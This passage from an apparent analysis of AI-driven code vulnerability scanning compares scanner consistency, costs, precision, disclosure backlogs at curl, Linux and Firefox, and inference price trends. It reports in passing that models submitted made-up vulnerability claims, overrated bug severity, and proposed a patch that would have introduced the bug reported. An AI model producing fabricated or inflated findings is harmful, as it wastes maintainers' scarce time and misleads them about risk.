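Scans with similar totals can also report very different findings. Contrast Security ran its simple Sonnet scan three times on the 50,000-line application and got 45, 47 and 47 findings. Only 6 of about 35 distinct findings appeared in all three runs, and about half appeared in just one. Each run must also have contained many duplicates, since its total exceeded the number of distinct findings across all three. Opus was slightly more consistent, with 7 of about 28 findings appearing in all three runs.

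Different scanners disagreed even more. Contrast compared its simple scan and its specialised agents with Claude Security, Anthropic's commercial scanner. By its count, the three scanners produced 59 distinct findings, of which 42 were reported by only one scanner each and three by all three. Those counts imply 79 reports in total, but the scanners returned 63. Agreement still seems likely to be low, but the exact share is unreliable.

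Keeping only the reports that appeared in every run worked well in the Snyk tests, but in Contrast's results, requiring all the scanners to agree would have discarded the two clearest real bugs. Both were faulty permission checks that the specialised agents and Claude Security reported but the simple scan did not.

Inconsistent results also make it harder to track repairs. Semgrep notes that many bug-tracking systems treat a vulnerability as fixed once a scan stops reporting it. If a model misses the bug in one run and finds it again in the next, the team may get a second ticket for the same problem.

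### Running a cheap model many times

Hacktron sells a scanner that prepares code before a model searches it, by building a call graph, recording where the code handles data and logins, and collecting documentation. Hacktron tested eight models on material prepared this way from oauth2-proxy, a program that controls access to websites. A Hacktron researcher had already found two serious flaws in the program with Claude Code, using about $200 in tokens and one to two days of work.

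| Model | First flaw found | Second flaw found | Findings per run | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 of 7 | 5 of 7 | about 260 | $79 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | about 30 | $12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 | about 490 | $10 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | about 78 | $2.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | about 264 | $3.70 |

Hacktron concludes that running a small model several times is better value than running a large one once, but its comparison leaves out the cost of checking the findings, which changes the conclusion for some models. If the runs are independent, five runs of GPT-5.4 would have at least a 90% chance of finding each flaw and would cost $60. GPT-5.4-nano would need 22 runs, at about the same total cost, and would produce around 1,700 findings instead of 150, although many would be repeats.

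Flash Lite did best on tokens. Hacktron suspects this is partly because it had developed its prompts with that model. But if reviewing each finding costs $50, reviewing one Flash Lite run would cost $13,200, compared with $7,500 for all five GPT-5.4 runs. With a $1 automatic check, the gap almost disappears. The best model therefore depends on how much the company spends to check each finding.

Hacktron also says its workflow found the flaws for about $12, while running an agent on every file would have cost thousands of dollars. The $12 excludes validation and appears to exclude code preparation, which Hacktron did once for all the models. The cost of a full scan wasn't measured, since nobody ran the agents on every file. Reaching $2,000 would take about 70 files at Vidoc Security's upper limit of $30 per file, or more than 3,000 at the 63 cents per file estimated for a Carlini-style run.

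### Independent tests of commercial scanners

The security researcher Joshua Rogers tested five commercial products in 2025 and reported the results in *Hacking with AI SASTs*. None of the companies paid him, though he says he would accept payment to use their tools on open-source software. In sample code with deliberate flaws, ZeroPath found nearly all the flaws, Almanax found 85% and Corgea found 80%. Gecko and Amplify found almost none.

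Results on sample code didn't predict results on real projects very well. Almanax found very few problems in larger codebases and seemed to miss flaws that involved several files. Corgea found major problems in large projects, but about half its reports were false. None of the products found a bug Rogers already knew about, an endless loop in a popular package for measuring images, even after he wrote a rule telling them to look for endless loops.

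Some of the products skip code without making this clear, so a customer might reasonably assume that a "full scan" covers everything. Almanax left out any directory named "tests", and if a repository contained several applications, Corgea scanned only the one it identified as dominant. ZeroPath appeared to come closer to full coverage, at least for custom rules, because judging from its logs, it applied each rule to every function.

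Rogers then sent ZeroPath's results to the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. By the time of his follow-up, *Retrospective*, they had fixed about 150 of the bugs, and the lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, had told Rogers that around 20% of the reports were false. Before fixing these bugs, the project had fixed every warning from several conventional analysers.

Simon Willison quotes Stenberg's early impression that the curl bugs were mostly smaller ones, with perhaps one or two actual security flaws. ZeroPath's precision was therefore about 80% for bugs of any kind but perhaps only 1% for vulnerabilities. Rogers had asked the scanners to report ordinary bugs too, so the low security figure isn't necessarily a fault. But the 80% figure could easily mislead a buyer who cares only about security.

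Vendors' own tests tend to show better results. Corgea's *Given enough inference all bugs all shallow* reports that its second version found 34 of 49 known flaws in a small application with no false reports. The product may have improved since Rogers tested an earlier version, but the small application was also much easier to analyse than the projects on which he got so many false reports.

In August 2026, Semgrep tested Claude Security, which then ran on a Mythos model, on four codebases (*We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*, 2026). The codebases contained 144 known cases of one type of access-control flaw, which lets a user open someone else's records. Claude Security found 20 of them (13.9% recall) with 80% precision. Claude Opus 5, given only a prompt, had 38.2% recall and 76.5% precision at $22 per run.

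The comparison is unfair to Claude Security in one way, because it looked for many kinds of flaw while the other models looked for one. Semgrep also used a model to match Claude Security's findings to the known flaws, but used fixed rules to match the other models' findings. The lists of known flaws may have differed too, since Semgrep's cost and recall figures for another model, GLM 5.2, imply about 117 flaws instead of 144.

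Semgrep sells a competing product and acknowledges its commercial interest. It found that GPT-5.6 Sol's recall varied by a factor of 6.5 depending on the surrounding tools and prompts, so a product's results can differ greatly from those of the model it uses.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic charge

Anthropic charges for Claude Security by the token, with no platform fee. Anthropic's *Use Claude Security* offers eligible business customers up to $25,000 a month in free usage for two months, ending in December 2026. In Contrast's test, an earlier version running on Opus 4.7 cost $236 to scan 50,000 lines. At that rate, $25,000 would cover about 5.3 million lines, but Claude Security now runs on a Mythos model, so the cost may differ.

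OpenAI also charges by the token for the cloud version of its scanner, according to the help page *Codex Security*. Customers must agree before paid use begins, and scanning pauses when the money runs out. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Codex Security CLI Goes Open Source* that independent tests of the command-line version on a nine-file repository cost $1.46 to $8.54 per scan. Vaughan concludes that a commonly cited price of $0.02 per thousand lines doesn't hold in practice, because the cost depends on how long the agent reasons.

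That price is realistic for a different kind of scan. Fort's single-pass scan of the FreeBSD kernel cost less than $0.02 per thousand lines. On Contrast's 50,000-line application, the simple scan cost about $0.06 per thousand lines, the specialised agents cost $1, and Claude Security cost $4.72. A price per line is therefore almost meaningless without a description of the method.

Some vendors charge per developer instead. Rogers puts the price of a commercial scanner at $40 to $50 per developer. With this pricing, scanning more code costs the customer nothing extra, but the vendor pays for the tokens and so has a reason to skip some files. A vendor that passes the token bill on to the customer has less reason to skip code or keep scans short.

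Anthropic's scanner now uses both of the strategies compared here. It starts with a baseline scan and then scans changes according to their risk and complexity (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Security can now spot vulnerabilities that reappear in code*). For large repositories, Anthropic recommends limiting the scan to chosen folders. Scanning only the changes saves money, but a bug that the baseline scan misses could go unnoticed as long as nobody edits the code around it. This could happen often, because repeated scans differ so much.

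Neither company publishes a general false-positive rate for its commercial scanner. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* reports that false positives fell by more than 50% during the test period but doesn't give the starting rate. The rate could have fallen from 80% to just under 40%, or from 10% to just under 5%. Anthropic says that thousands of organisations have found more than a million vulnerabilities with Claude Security since April, but KIberblick's *Claude Security prüft Repos jetzt im Dauerlauf* (2026) points out that nobody has independently checked that number.

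Anthropic has published better evidence for OSS Scanner, its free service for open-source projects. Penetration testers, who look for weaknesses by attacking systems, examined 97 high- and critical-severity findings from an early version. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* that 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated other reports, and one was invalid. That is 99% precision, or 88% if duplicates count as misses. The figures don't cover less severe findings or show how many bugs the scanner missed.

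### The missing columns

The table brings together the figures that companies and testers have disclosed. A dash means that the figure is missing.

| Test or deployment | Code | Unit | Model cost | Reports | Confirmed bugs | Who confirmed them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | 145 repositories | Area and attack class | – | 7,245 sent to teams | – | – |
| Contrast Security, simple scan | 1.8 million lines | – | $315 | 3,560 | – | – |
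| Contrast Security, Claude Security | 50,000 lines | – | $236 | 19 | At least 2 | Contrast's staff |
| Tenable, Mythos Preview | – | Kind of abuse and code path | $41,700 a month for one analyst | – | – | – |
| Semgrep, Claude Code in 2025 | Over 800,000 lines | Application and bug class | $114 | 330 | 46 | Semgrep's researchers |
| Semgrep, Claude Security in 2026 | Four codebases | – | – | – | 20 | A model, using flaws people had checked |
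| Rogers, ZeroPath on curl | One project | Function, for custom rules | – | Over 200 | About 150, mostly not security flaws | curl's maintainers |
| Pogorelec, Anthropic's OSS Scanner | 48 projects | – | – | 97 checked | 96, including 11 duplicates | Penetration testers |

Model cost and the number of confirmed bugs are the figures most often missing, and they rarely appear together. Only Semgrep's 2025 test of Claude Code gives both with an exact bug count, but the model it used is long out of date.

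None of these sources reports how long reviewers spent on each finding. Contrast calculated its 1,780 hours by assuming 30 minutes per finding, and Semgrep's researchers checked 445 reports by hand but didn't publish their hours. A company running its own trial could easily record this time, and would probably learn more about the total cost from it than from the token bill.

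## What happens to the reports: review, disclosure and repair

The people who receive these reports haven't published their hours either, but several have published how many reports are waiting at each step. Anthropic has the largest record. In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues wrote that outside experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of the 198 reports they reviewed, and that maintainers had fully patched under 1% of the bugs found. Anthropic (2026) now runs a public dashboard showing what Mythos and its other models have found in open-source software. The table compares the dashboard's counts for 2 November with the May counts in Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human*.

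| Stage | 22 May | 2 November | Added per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | 638 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 | 191 |
| Judged real by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 | 183 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 149 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 | 93 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | 23 |

Candidates arrive more than three times as fast as the firms review them. At the current pace, the firms would need about three years to review the remaining 31,590 candidates, even if the models found nothing more. The 629 patches amount to 1.7% of the candidates and 12% of the reported bugs. At 23 patches a week, maintainers would take almost four years to fix the other 4,458 reported bugs. The real pace of patching is probably somewhat faster, because Anthropic can miss a patch that a project ships without an advisory.

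Anthropic calls human review the rate-limiting step, but judging by its own figures, the worst delay seems to come later. The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 reviewed findings had gone to maintainers. The other 4,147 presumably include some duplicates, but Anthropic also says it is holding back many confirmed bugs for lack of capacity. Another 3,225 findings went to maintainers without an outside check, sometimes at the maintainers' request. Maintainers therefore had to do the checking for nearly two-thirds of the reports.

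The backlog probably has causes besides cost. Reviewing 31,590 candidates would cost $1.6 million at $50 each, or $16 million at the top of the range that Pesoli and colleagues assume. By comparison, OpenAI spent $1.2 million on one search of the Linux kernel. Qualified reviewers are harder to get than tokens, and faster review would send more reports to maintainers who already can't keep up. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), some maintainers have asked the company to slow down.

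### Do the checked reports represent the rest?

By May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. These made up roughly nine in ten of all the findings reviewed, but the model had given such a rating to only 27% of the candidates, so the sample was clearly not random. Echo, a software supply-chain company that compiled the May figures for Help Net Security, warns that the 91% success rate may describe only the best candidates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or vulnerability hypothesis before triage, so the unreviewed candidates may include many weak guesses.

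However, the success rate hasn't fallen as the firms have reviewed more findings. Of the 4,476 they reviewed between May and November, 96% were real. Better models or better sorting before review could explain the improvement. Anthropic could estimate what share of the unreviewed candidates are real by having the firms check 200 of them at random, which would cost between $10,000 and $100,000 at Pesoli and colleagues' rates. If about 90% were real, the estimate would be accurate to within four or five percentage points.

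The 89% agreement on severity in the 198 early reports has held up less well. Of the 1,752 findings rated high or critical, 90.6% were real, but reviewers kept only 62.4% at those levels, or 69% of the real ones. The 89% counted only exact matches, a stricter test than staying in the top two levels, so the early reports were evidently a favourable sample, at least for severe bugs.

Maintainers agree with the model's severity ratings even less. Help Net Security compares ratings for 27 published bugs that had a CVE. The model's rating matched the later one in 13 cases and was too high in another 13. Of the eight bugs it rated critical, only one kept that rating. Garrity (2026) reports in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that, among findings rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Published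 bugs may not be typical either, but the model overrated them in both comparisons.

Garrity, who works for the vulnerability-data company VulnCheck, also doubts that so many findings are real, because Anthropic's public ledger listed 245 withdrawn findings and only 202 fixed ones. This is weak evidence, because Anthropic also marks a finding as withdrawn if it repeats a known issue or if an edit to its details creates a new ledger entry. A stronger reason for caution is that Anthropic counts a finding as real even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it. The 94% success rate may therefore overstate how many reports are useful to the people who get them.

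### Proving that a report is real

A maintainer who gets a report has to confirm that the bug is real, check whether anyone has already reported it, decide how much it matters, and write and release a fix. Each job has its own queue, and automation has mainly shortened the queue for confirming bugs.

Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* in May 2026 that curl was getting more than one security report a day, about twice the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate. In 2025, the main problem had been false reports. curl had paid for vulnerability reports since 2019, and the programme had produced 87 confirmed vulnerabilities for over $100,000. The share of submissions that turned out to be vulnerabilities fell from more than 15% in earlier years to below 5% in 2025, as people sent in claims that a model had made up. curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026 to remove the incentive.

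By the spring, the confirmed share had returned to about 15% or 16%, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of one of Stenberg's posts. Because the reports are better, curl's team now reads six or seven for each vulnerability, compared with more than 20 in 2025. But the number of reports also doubled, so the team has at least six times as many vulnerabilities to repair and announce, and more work overall.

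Reports to the Linux kernel's security list have also increased. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, a longtime kernel maintainer, who says the list got two or three reports a week about two years earlier and perhaps ten a week in 2025, with low-quality AI-generated reports accounting for the increase. In early 2026, it got five to ten a day. Most were correct, and the list had to bring in more maintainers to handle them.

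In early experiments described in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Mozilla had models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 read high-risk Firefox code without running it, but they produced too many false reports to be practical. Mozilla then built a system on top of its fuzzing infrastructure in which an agent writes and runs a test for each suspected bug, and the system dismisses any bug the agent can't reproduce. Mozilla credits the improvement in its reports to both better models and this kind of testing, but doesn't separate their effects.

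A sanitizer makes such tests very convincing for memory errors. No program should ever use memory it has already released, so the sanitizer can detect this error without any information about the project. It records where the program released the memory and where it used it again. The maintainer then usually needs to check mainly whether the test is realistic, since it might call an internal function with values that no real caller would supply.

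A test for a permission or logic bug can show what the program does but not what it should do. If an ordinary user can change a setting, the program runs normally whether or not the project meant to allow it. Stenberg reports that a Mythos scan of curl in May flagged five vulnerabilities as "confirmed", but three were behaviour that curl's documentation already described. A working test for those three would only have shown that curl behaves as documented. None of the five was a memory error, so a sanitizer couldn't have settled whether any of them was a real vulnerability.

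One of the Firefox bugs that Mozilla published shows the same limit. Firefox runs web pages in restricted processes so that an attacker who takes over a page doesn't control the whole browser. The model found that a compromised page process could send any image to the privileged main process for decoding. This doesn't cause a crash, and it is dangerous only if the image decoder also has a bug. Mozilla describes this reasoning about trust as difficult to automate.

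How much a sanitizer helps therefore depends on the project. About two-thirds of the 95 CVEs that Anthropic lists publicly are out-of-bounds reads or writes, or uses of freed memory. curl is written in C, where memory errors are common, but the May scan found none. The scan's report, which Stenberg quotes, partly attributes this to curl being one of the most heavily fuzzed and audited C codebases. Anthropic's list may overrepresent memory errors, partly because its agents can prove them easily.

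### Removing duplicates

Automation has increased the number of duplicate reports. Tarreau says that two people had never before reported the same bug to the kernel's list, and that by early 2026 it was happening daily. In May, Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel project, called the list "almost entirely unmanageable" in his announcement of *Kernel prepatch 7.1-rc4*. People with the same tools were finding the same bugs, and maintainers spent their time forwarding reports or explaining that someone had fixed the problem a week or a month earlier.

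*Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable*, from Tom's Hardware, attributes duplicate reports to the list being private, since people outside it can't see what others have already submitted. An auditor can remove duplicates from its own results, as Cloudflare did when it discarded 39% of its findings as duplicates, but it can't compare its findings with reports that others have sent privately.

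The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* now tells reporters to treat bugs found with AI as public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at the same time, often on the same day. Reporters should still keep the working test private unless a maintainer asks for it. Reporting bugs on public lists makes duplicates easier to spot, but attackers can read those lists too.

Waiting also creates duplicates. Garrity found 18 bugs in Anthropic's ledger that projects had patched before Anthropic reported them. Some duplicates get past the review firms and Anthropic's own checks. In November, Anthropic had to lower its count of reported bugs after discovering that many repeated its other findings.

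Duplicate reports weaken the case for scanning everything in a popular project. If five teams run similar models over the same code and all report the same bug, the first report is useful and the other four only take up the maintainers' time. Finding a bug is also less valuable if somebody else would have reported it a week later, so each team should expect a lower return than its count of real bugs suggests.

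### Judging how much a bug matters

On 5 November 2026, Anthropic's OSS Scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. The scanner had rated one of them medium and the rest low. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's initial verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the 45 cases the scanner reported, 41 (91%) needed fixing, but only 11% of the 45 were vulnerabilities and 80% were plain bugs. Of the ordinary reports to curl earlier in 2026, about 43% were plain bugs. Part of the difference arose because curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability.

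This is consistent with the penetration testers' result that nearly all the reports they checked from the same scanner described real bugs. They looked only at severe findings and checked whether the bugs existed, which is little evidence of whether they matter.

Models have trouble judging how serious a flaw is because much of the evidence isn't in the source code. Mythos rated a flaw in Temporal Server, a system for running workflows, as critical. Help Net Security reports that the maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10 because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. Stenberg says that at curl, models put together odd sequences of options that produce unexpected results but are unlikely to be used by any real application.

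People also have to make this judgement when a report is correct. Curl's team spent several hours reviewing the five "confirmed" Mythos findings and concluded that only one was a vulnerability, of low severity. According to the Linux kernel documentation, most bugs sent to the security team are regular bugs. GitHub's extra model stage, which removed about half of the low-severity reports, is one of the few measured attempts to reduce the number of reports people must review.

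Mozilla usually doesn't work out whether an attacker could exploit a bug. If a sanitizer reports a typical memory error that normal browsing can trigger, Mozilla rates the bug high severity and fixes it. Of the 271 Mythos bugs that Mozilla announced for Firefox 150, it rated 180 high, 80 moderate and 11 low. Skipping the exploitability analysis saves work and avoids wrongly dismissing a dangerous bug, but it means fixing some bugs that may never have been dangerous. A project with few developers might not have time for those extra fixes.

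Pressure from reports can also lead projects to change code for the wrong reason. SRLabs' *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck* describes a proposal for OpenSC, a smart-card library, to replace a C function that automated tools often flag. One commentator thought the developers wanted to stop the reports and didn't necessarily believe the change made the library safer. SRLabs sells code audits by human experts, so it has an interest in the view that expert judgement is scarce.

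The kernel's rules also advise reporters not to take up a maintainer's time with unimportant bugs in a file that has only one maintainer and hasn't changed in more than a year, because its users have probably disappeared. Searching such files adds to the cost of an exhaustive scan. A filter could exclude most of them at almost no cost, using only the project's change history and list of maintainers. It would need exceptions, since some old code is still widely used because it works.

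### Writing and shipping the fix

Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 Firefox security bugs in a typical month of 2025 and 423 in April 2026. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort, about four fixes per contributor, and others tested fixes, sorted reports and managed releases. Mozilla says the work took long days. It could use the same models to write patches as to find bugs, but it still needed people to write and review the code.

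Few open-source projects can call on that many developers. In May, Anthropic said that high- and critical-severity bugs found by Mythos took two weeks to patch on average. But maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 such bugs reported by then, so the average could not yet include the slowest repairs. Companies that used Claude Security patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic attributes their speed largely to their fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure.

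Even when a bug is urgent and the proof is excellent, the fix takes a while to reach users. On 15 September, Anthropic reported a use-after-free in curl's handling of HTTP/2 uploads and included a complete environment for reproducing it. Curl's security team confirmed the bug within hours and rated it high severity, which it rarely does. The fixed version came out on 14 October, 29 days after the report, even though curl had shortened its release cycle by two weeks. The developers chose not to rush, partly to avoid introducing new mistakes, and the same release fixed 21 other vulnerabilities.

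Repairs can also lead to more reports. Stenberg says that whenever curl announces new vulnerabilities, researchers have their models look for similar mistakes elsewhere and for gaps in the fixes. This is useful because it finds incomplete repairs, but the new reports arrive just after the team has dealt with the previous ones.

curl has responded by controlling how reports arrive. It refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026 so that its maintainers could rest. They had feared an avalanche in August, but only seven reports came in during the first week, one of them a real vulnerability, according to Stenberg's weekly update of 8 August 2026. The relief didn't last. Since 26 October, curl has handled all low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public, in the hope that more people will help to assess and fix them. Stenberg acknowledges that this gives attackers a little more time to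 use the bugs, and says the volume of reports left the project no choice.

### When a report comes with a proof and a patch

If reporters supplied a working test, an accurate severity rating and a good patch, each report would cost much less to review, and scanning more code would be worthwhile again. In the invented example, under the stopping rule, the functions that selection discarded are not worth scanning when each report costs $50 to review, but they become worth scanning if that cost falls by about a quarter, to below about $37.

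Maintainers confirm that reports with a proposed fix and a test help them. In *Documentation*, a proposed change to the Linux kernel's reporting rules, Tarreau (2026) says that reports usually meet the required standard when the reporter has verified both the bug and the fix. The kernel documentation adds that even a wrong fix can save time if the reporter has tested it, because it helps developers understand the bug. Stenberg considers a patch valuable if it gets 80% of the way to a fix, and curl's developers can turn the reporter's test into a permanent one.

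Curl's small team was evidently able to handle many model-generated findings when they came from a few tools that did the work well. AISLE says that curl attributed 24 proposed code changes and five CVEs to its system in the months before the bounty ended. Stenberg estimates that AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over eight to ten months.

The patches are less reliable than the tests. Some of the OSS Scanner's patches for curl were almost exactly right, but in most cases a developer had to work through a long report and write the fix. When Stenberg published the results, 11 of the bugs were still unfixed. In the finding that was completely wrong, the scanner recommended replacing correct code with a version that had the very vulnerability it reported, so applying the patch without review would have made curl less safe.

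Repair also costs money, even when review is cheaper. Suppose each fix takes $1,000 of developers' time, including tests and release. A vulnerability worth $5,000 to find is then worth $4,000 after repair, but an ordinary bug that no user would run into may not be worth fixing. Most of the 41 problems in curl's batch were roughly of that kind. Wider scanning is worthwhile only if the extra findings matter enough to justify the repair, so a project that can't judge importance cheaply gains much less from good tests and patches.

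OpenAI's Linux search, which produced patches for 948 validated vulnerabilities, is a large test of this idea. At an hour per patch, one kernel maintainer would need about six months to review them all, which a project with many maintainers could manage. If each patch needed a full day of review, correction and testing, the work would take one person about four years.

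## Inference prices and token use from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI spent $1.2 million searching the Linux kernel in November 2026, seven months after Fort read the FreeBSD kernel for under $100. Models of a given ability have become far cheaper since 2024, but the strongest models still cost roughly as much as the strongest models did then. Agents also use far more tokens than single-pass reads.

### List prices

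The table shows input and output prices, in that order, per million tokens for each company's flagship model and a small one. The March 2024 prices come from Willison's *The new Claude 3 model family from Anthropic* (2024). The April 2026 prices for the flagship models and GPT-5.4-nano come from Fort. The rest come from the companies' own pages, including OpenAI's *GPT‑4o mini* (2024), OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) and Anthropic's *Pricing*.

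| Company and date | Flagship model | Price | Small model | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo (March) | $10 / $30 | GPT-4o mini (July) | $0.15 / $0.60 |
| OpenAI, August 2025 | GPT-5 | $1.25 / $10 | GPT-5 nano | $0.05 / $0.40 |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | GPT-5.4 | $2.50 / $15 | GPT-5.4-nano | $0.20 / $1.25 |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 |
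| Anthropic, March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | $15 / $75 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.25 / $1.25 |
| Anthropic, October 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | $15 / $75 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1 / $5 |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $5 / $25 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1 / $5 |
| Anthropic, late 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1 / $5 |

OpenAI's flagship now costs 20% less for input than in March 2024, but a third more for output. Prices were much lower in between. GPT-5 cost $1.25 per million input tokens, and *GPT-6 Astra* lists a price eight times that for a flagship released about a year later. Anthropic's flagship price has fallen by almost half since 2024, while the price of its small model has quadrupled. Prices for OpenAI's small models have gone up and down without a clear trend.

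Anthropic warns that Opus 4.7 and later models divide text into tokens differently and may use up to 35% more tokens for the same text. If that applies to Fable 5.2, reading code that used to be a million tokens could cost up to $10.80 instead of $8.

### The price of a fixed level of ability

Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that the price of reaching a given score on six benchmarks fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 per year. For GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions, the factor was 40. GPT-4 scored 33% in March 2023 and cost $37.50 per million tokens. In December 2024, Microsoft's small Phi 4 model scored 53% and cost $0.12 per million tokens. The fall between those two prices is a factor of about 27 per year, lower than Epoch AI's figure of 40 because Epoch AI fitted a trend line through all the prices.

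Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at an equivalent level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. The fastest drops came in the most recent year of the data, and Epoch AI cautions that they may not last. Because these prices are per token, a newer model that reasons for longer before answering can cost more per question than its token price suggests.

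Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, avoid this problem by using the cost of running a whole benchmark. They still find that the cost of constant performance fell rapidly, but note that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks came from using more expensive models. Some of the fall comes from cheaper hardware. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites their estimate that, with the effect of hardware removed, the cost for models with public weights fell by a factor of 3.22 a year (90% confidence interval 1.54 to 6.75).

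The rate of decline also depends on how hard the problems are. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues cite earlier work in which the cost of a correct answer fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on one set of mathematics problems, but only 3.23 a year on problems from a harder competition. None of these studies covers vulnerability detection, so an auditor can't assume that the faster rates apply to finding subtle bugs.

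Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found a much slower decline by tracking prices within each market tier. Prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones. This is probably closer to what customers see when they keep upgrading within the same tier.

Training efficiency is a separate matter. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale by assuming that

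score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α controls how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The scale makes it possible to compare models from different years, and Ho and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given capability falls about sixfold a year.

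Training cost grows roughly with model size multiplied by the amount of training data. If a developer uses a sixfold saving in training cost to shrink both by the same factor, the model becomes about 2.4 times smaller (the square root of six), and each token costs about 2.4 times less to generate, rather than six times less. The developer could instead spend the whole saving on a more capable model, and the price may then not fall at all. Flagship prices suggest that developers often do this.

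### How agents multiply tokens

Heelan's smaller prompt for o3 in 2025 had 27,000 tokens. In 2026, Tenable's eleven experts used 40 billion tokens in a month. Part of the growth comes from agents sending their earlier steps to the model again. If every step adds t tokens, the total input after n steps is

t + 2t + … + nt = tn(n + 1)/2

Suppose an agent starts with a 2,000-token file, adds 2,000 tokens at each later step, and resends the full context every time. After 50 steps, it has sent the model 2.55 million input tokens, 1,275 times as many as reading the file once would use.

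Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, measured token use by running eight models four times each on 500 real software problems. The agents used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a model answering a single coding question, and 1,200 times as many as a conversation about code. Input made up most of the cost, even with a discount for repeated text. Bai and colleagues call the growth in input exponential, but if each step adds a similar amount of text for the model to reread, total input grows with the square of the number of steps.

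The cost of a run is also hard to predict. The most expensive of a model's four runs on a problem typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and some runs used up to 30 times as many tokens as others. Success peaked at a middling cost, and the expensive runs viewed and edited the same files repeatedly more often.

Bai and colleagues also found that models generally used more tokens on problems they all failed than on ones they all solved. The difference was under 500,000 tokens for GPT-5 but about two million for Kimi-K2. They suspect that models can't reliably tell when a task is impossible. A scan that runs an agent on every file could therefore spend the most money on clean code, because most files contain no bug and the agent may keep looking for one. The models in the study were fixing software rather than searching for bugs, though, and an auditor can set a limit on each run.

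Newer models may need fewer steps. OpenAI reported in 2025 that GPT-5 used 45% fewer tool calls and 22% fewer output tokens than o3 on a similar set of software problems. In the example, cutting the number of steps from 50 to 27 would reduce the input by 70%. OpenAI also says it trained GPT-6 Astra to finish tasks with fewer tokens and retries.

Removing text from the agent's history can raise the total cost. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites a test in which removing 38.4% of the tokens returned by tools raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent took extra steps to work out what was missing and read it again.

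### Pricing one kernel

The FreeBSD kernel is a useful fixed amount of code for comparing prices. The directory in noperator's test had about 7.7 tokens per line. At that ratio, the kernel's 7.5 million lines come to about 58 million tokens, close to the 62 million that Heelan's ratio gives. The costs below are hypothetical.

At April 2026 prices, sending all this code to a model once would cost $12 with GPT-5.4-nano, $145 with GPT-5.4 and $1,450 with Mythos Preview. Output tokens cost more than input tokens. In noperator's test, GPT-5 mini generated about 1.1 output tokens for each input token and GPT-5 about 2.9, with both set to reason at length. Assuming one output token per input token, input and output together would cost $84, about $1,000 and $8,700.

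Anthropic's OpenBSD agent runs cost at most about $20 each on average. At $20 per run, one run on each of the 35,000 files would cost $700,000.

The next table uses prices that OpenAI listed in November 2026. The agent run is the 50-step example, with 25,000 output tokens in total and a discount for repeated input. GPT-6 Cyber is a security model that OpenAI offers only to approved customers.

| Model | Price | One read of every file | One agent run | An agent run on every file |
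|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $35 | $0.05 | $1,700 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $700 | $0.75 | $26,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $2,800 | $2.98 | $104,000 |
| GPT-6 Cyber | $20 / $100 | $7,000 | $9.90 | $347,000 |

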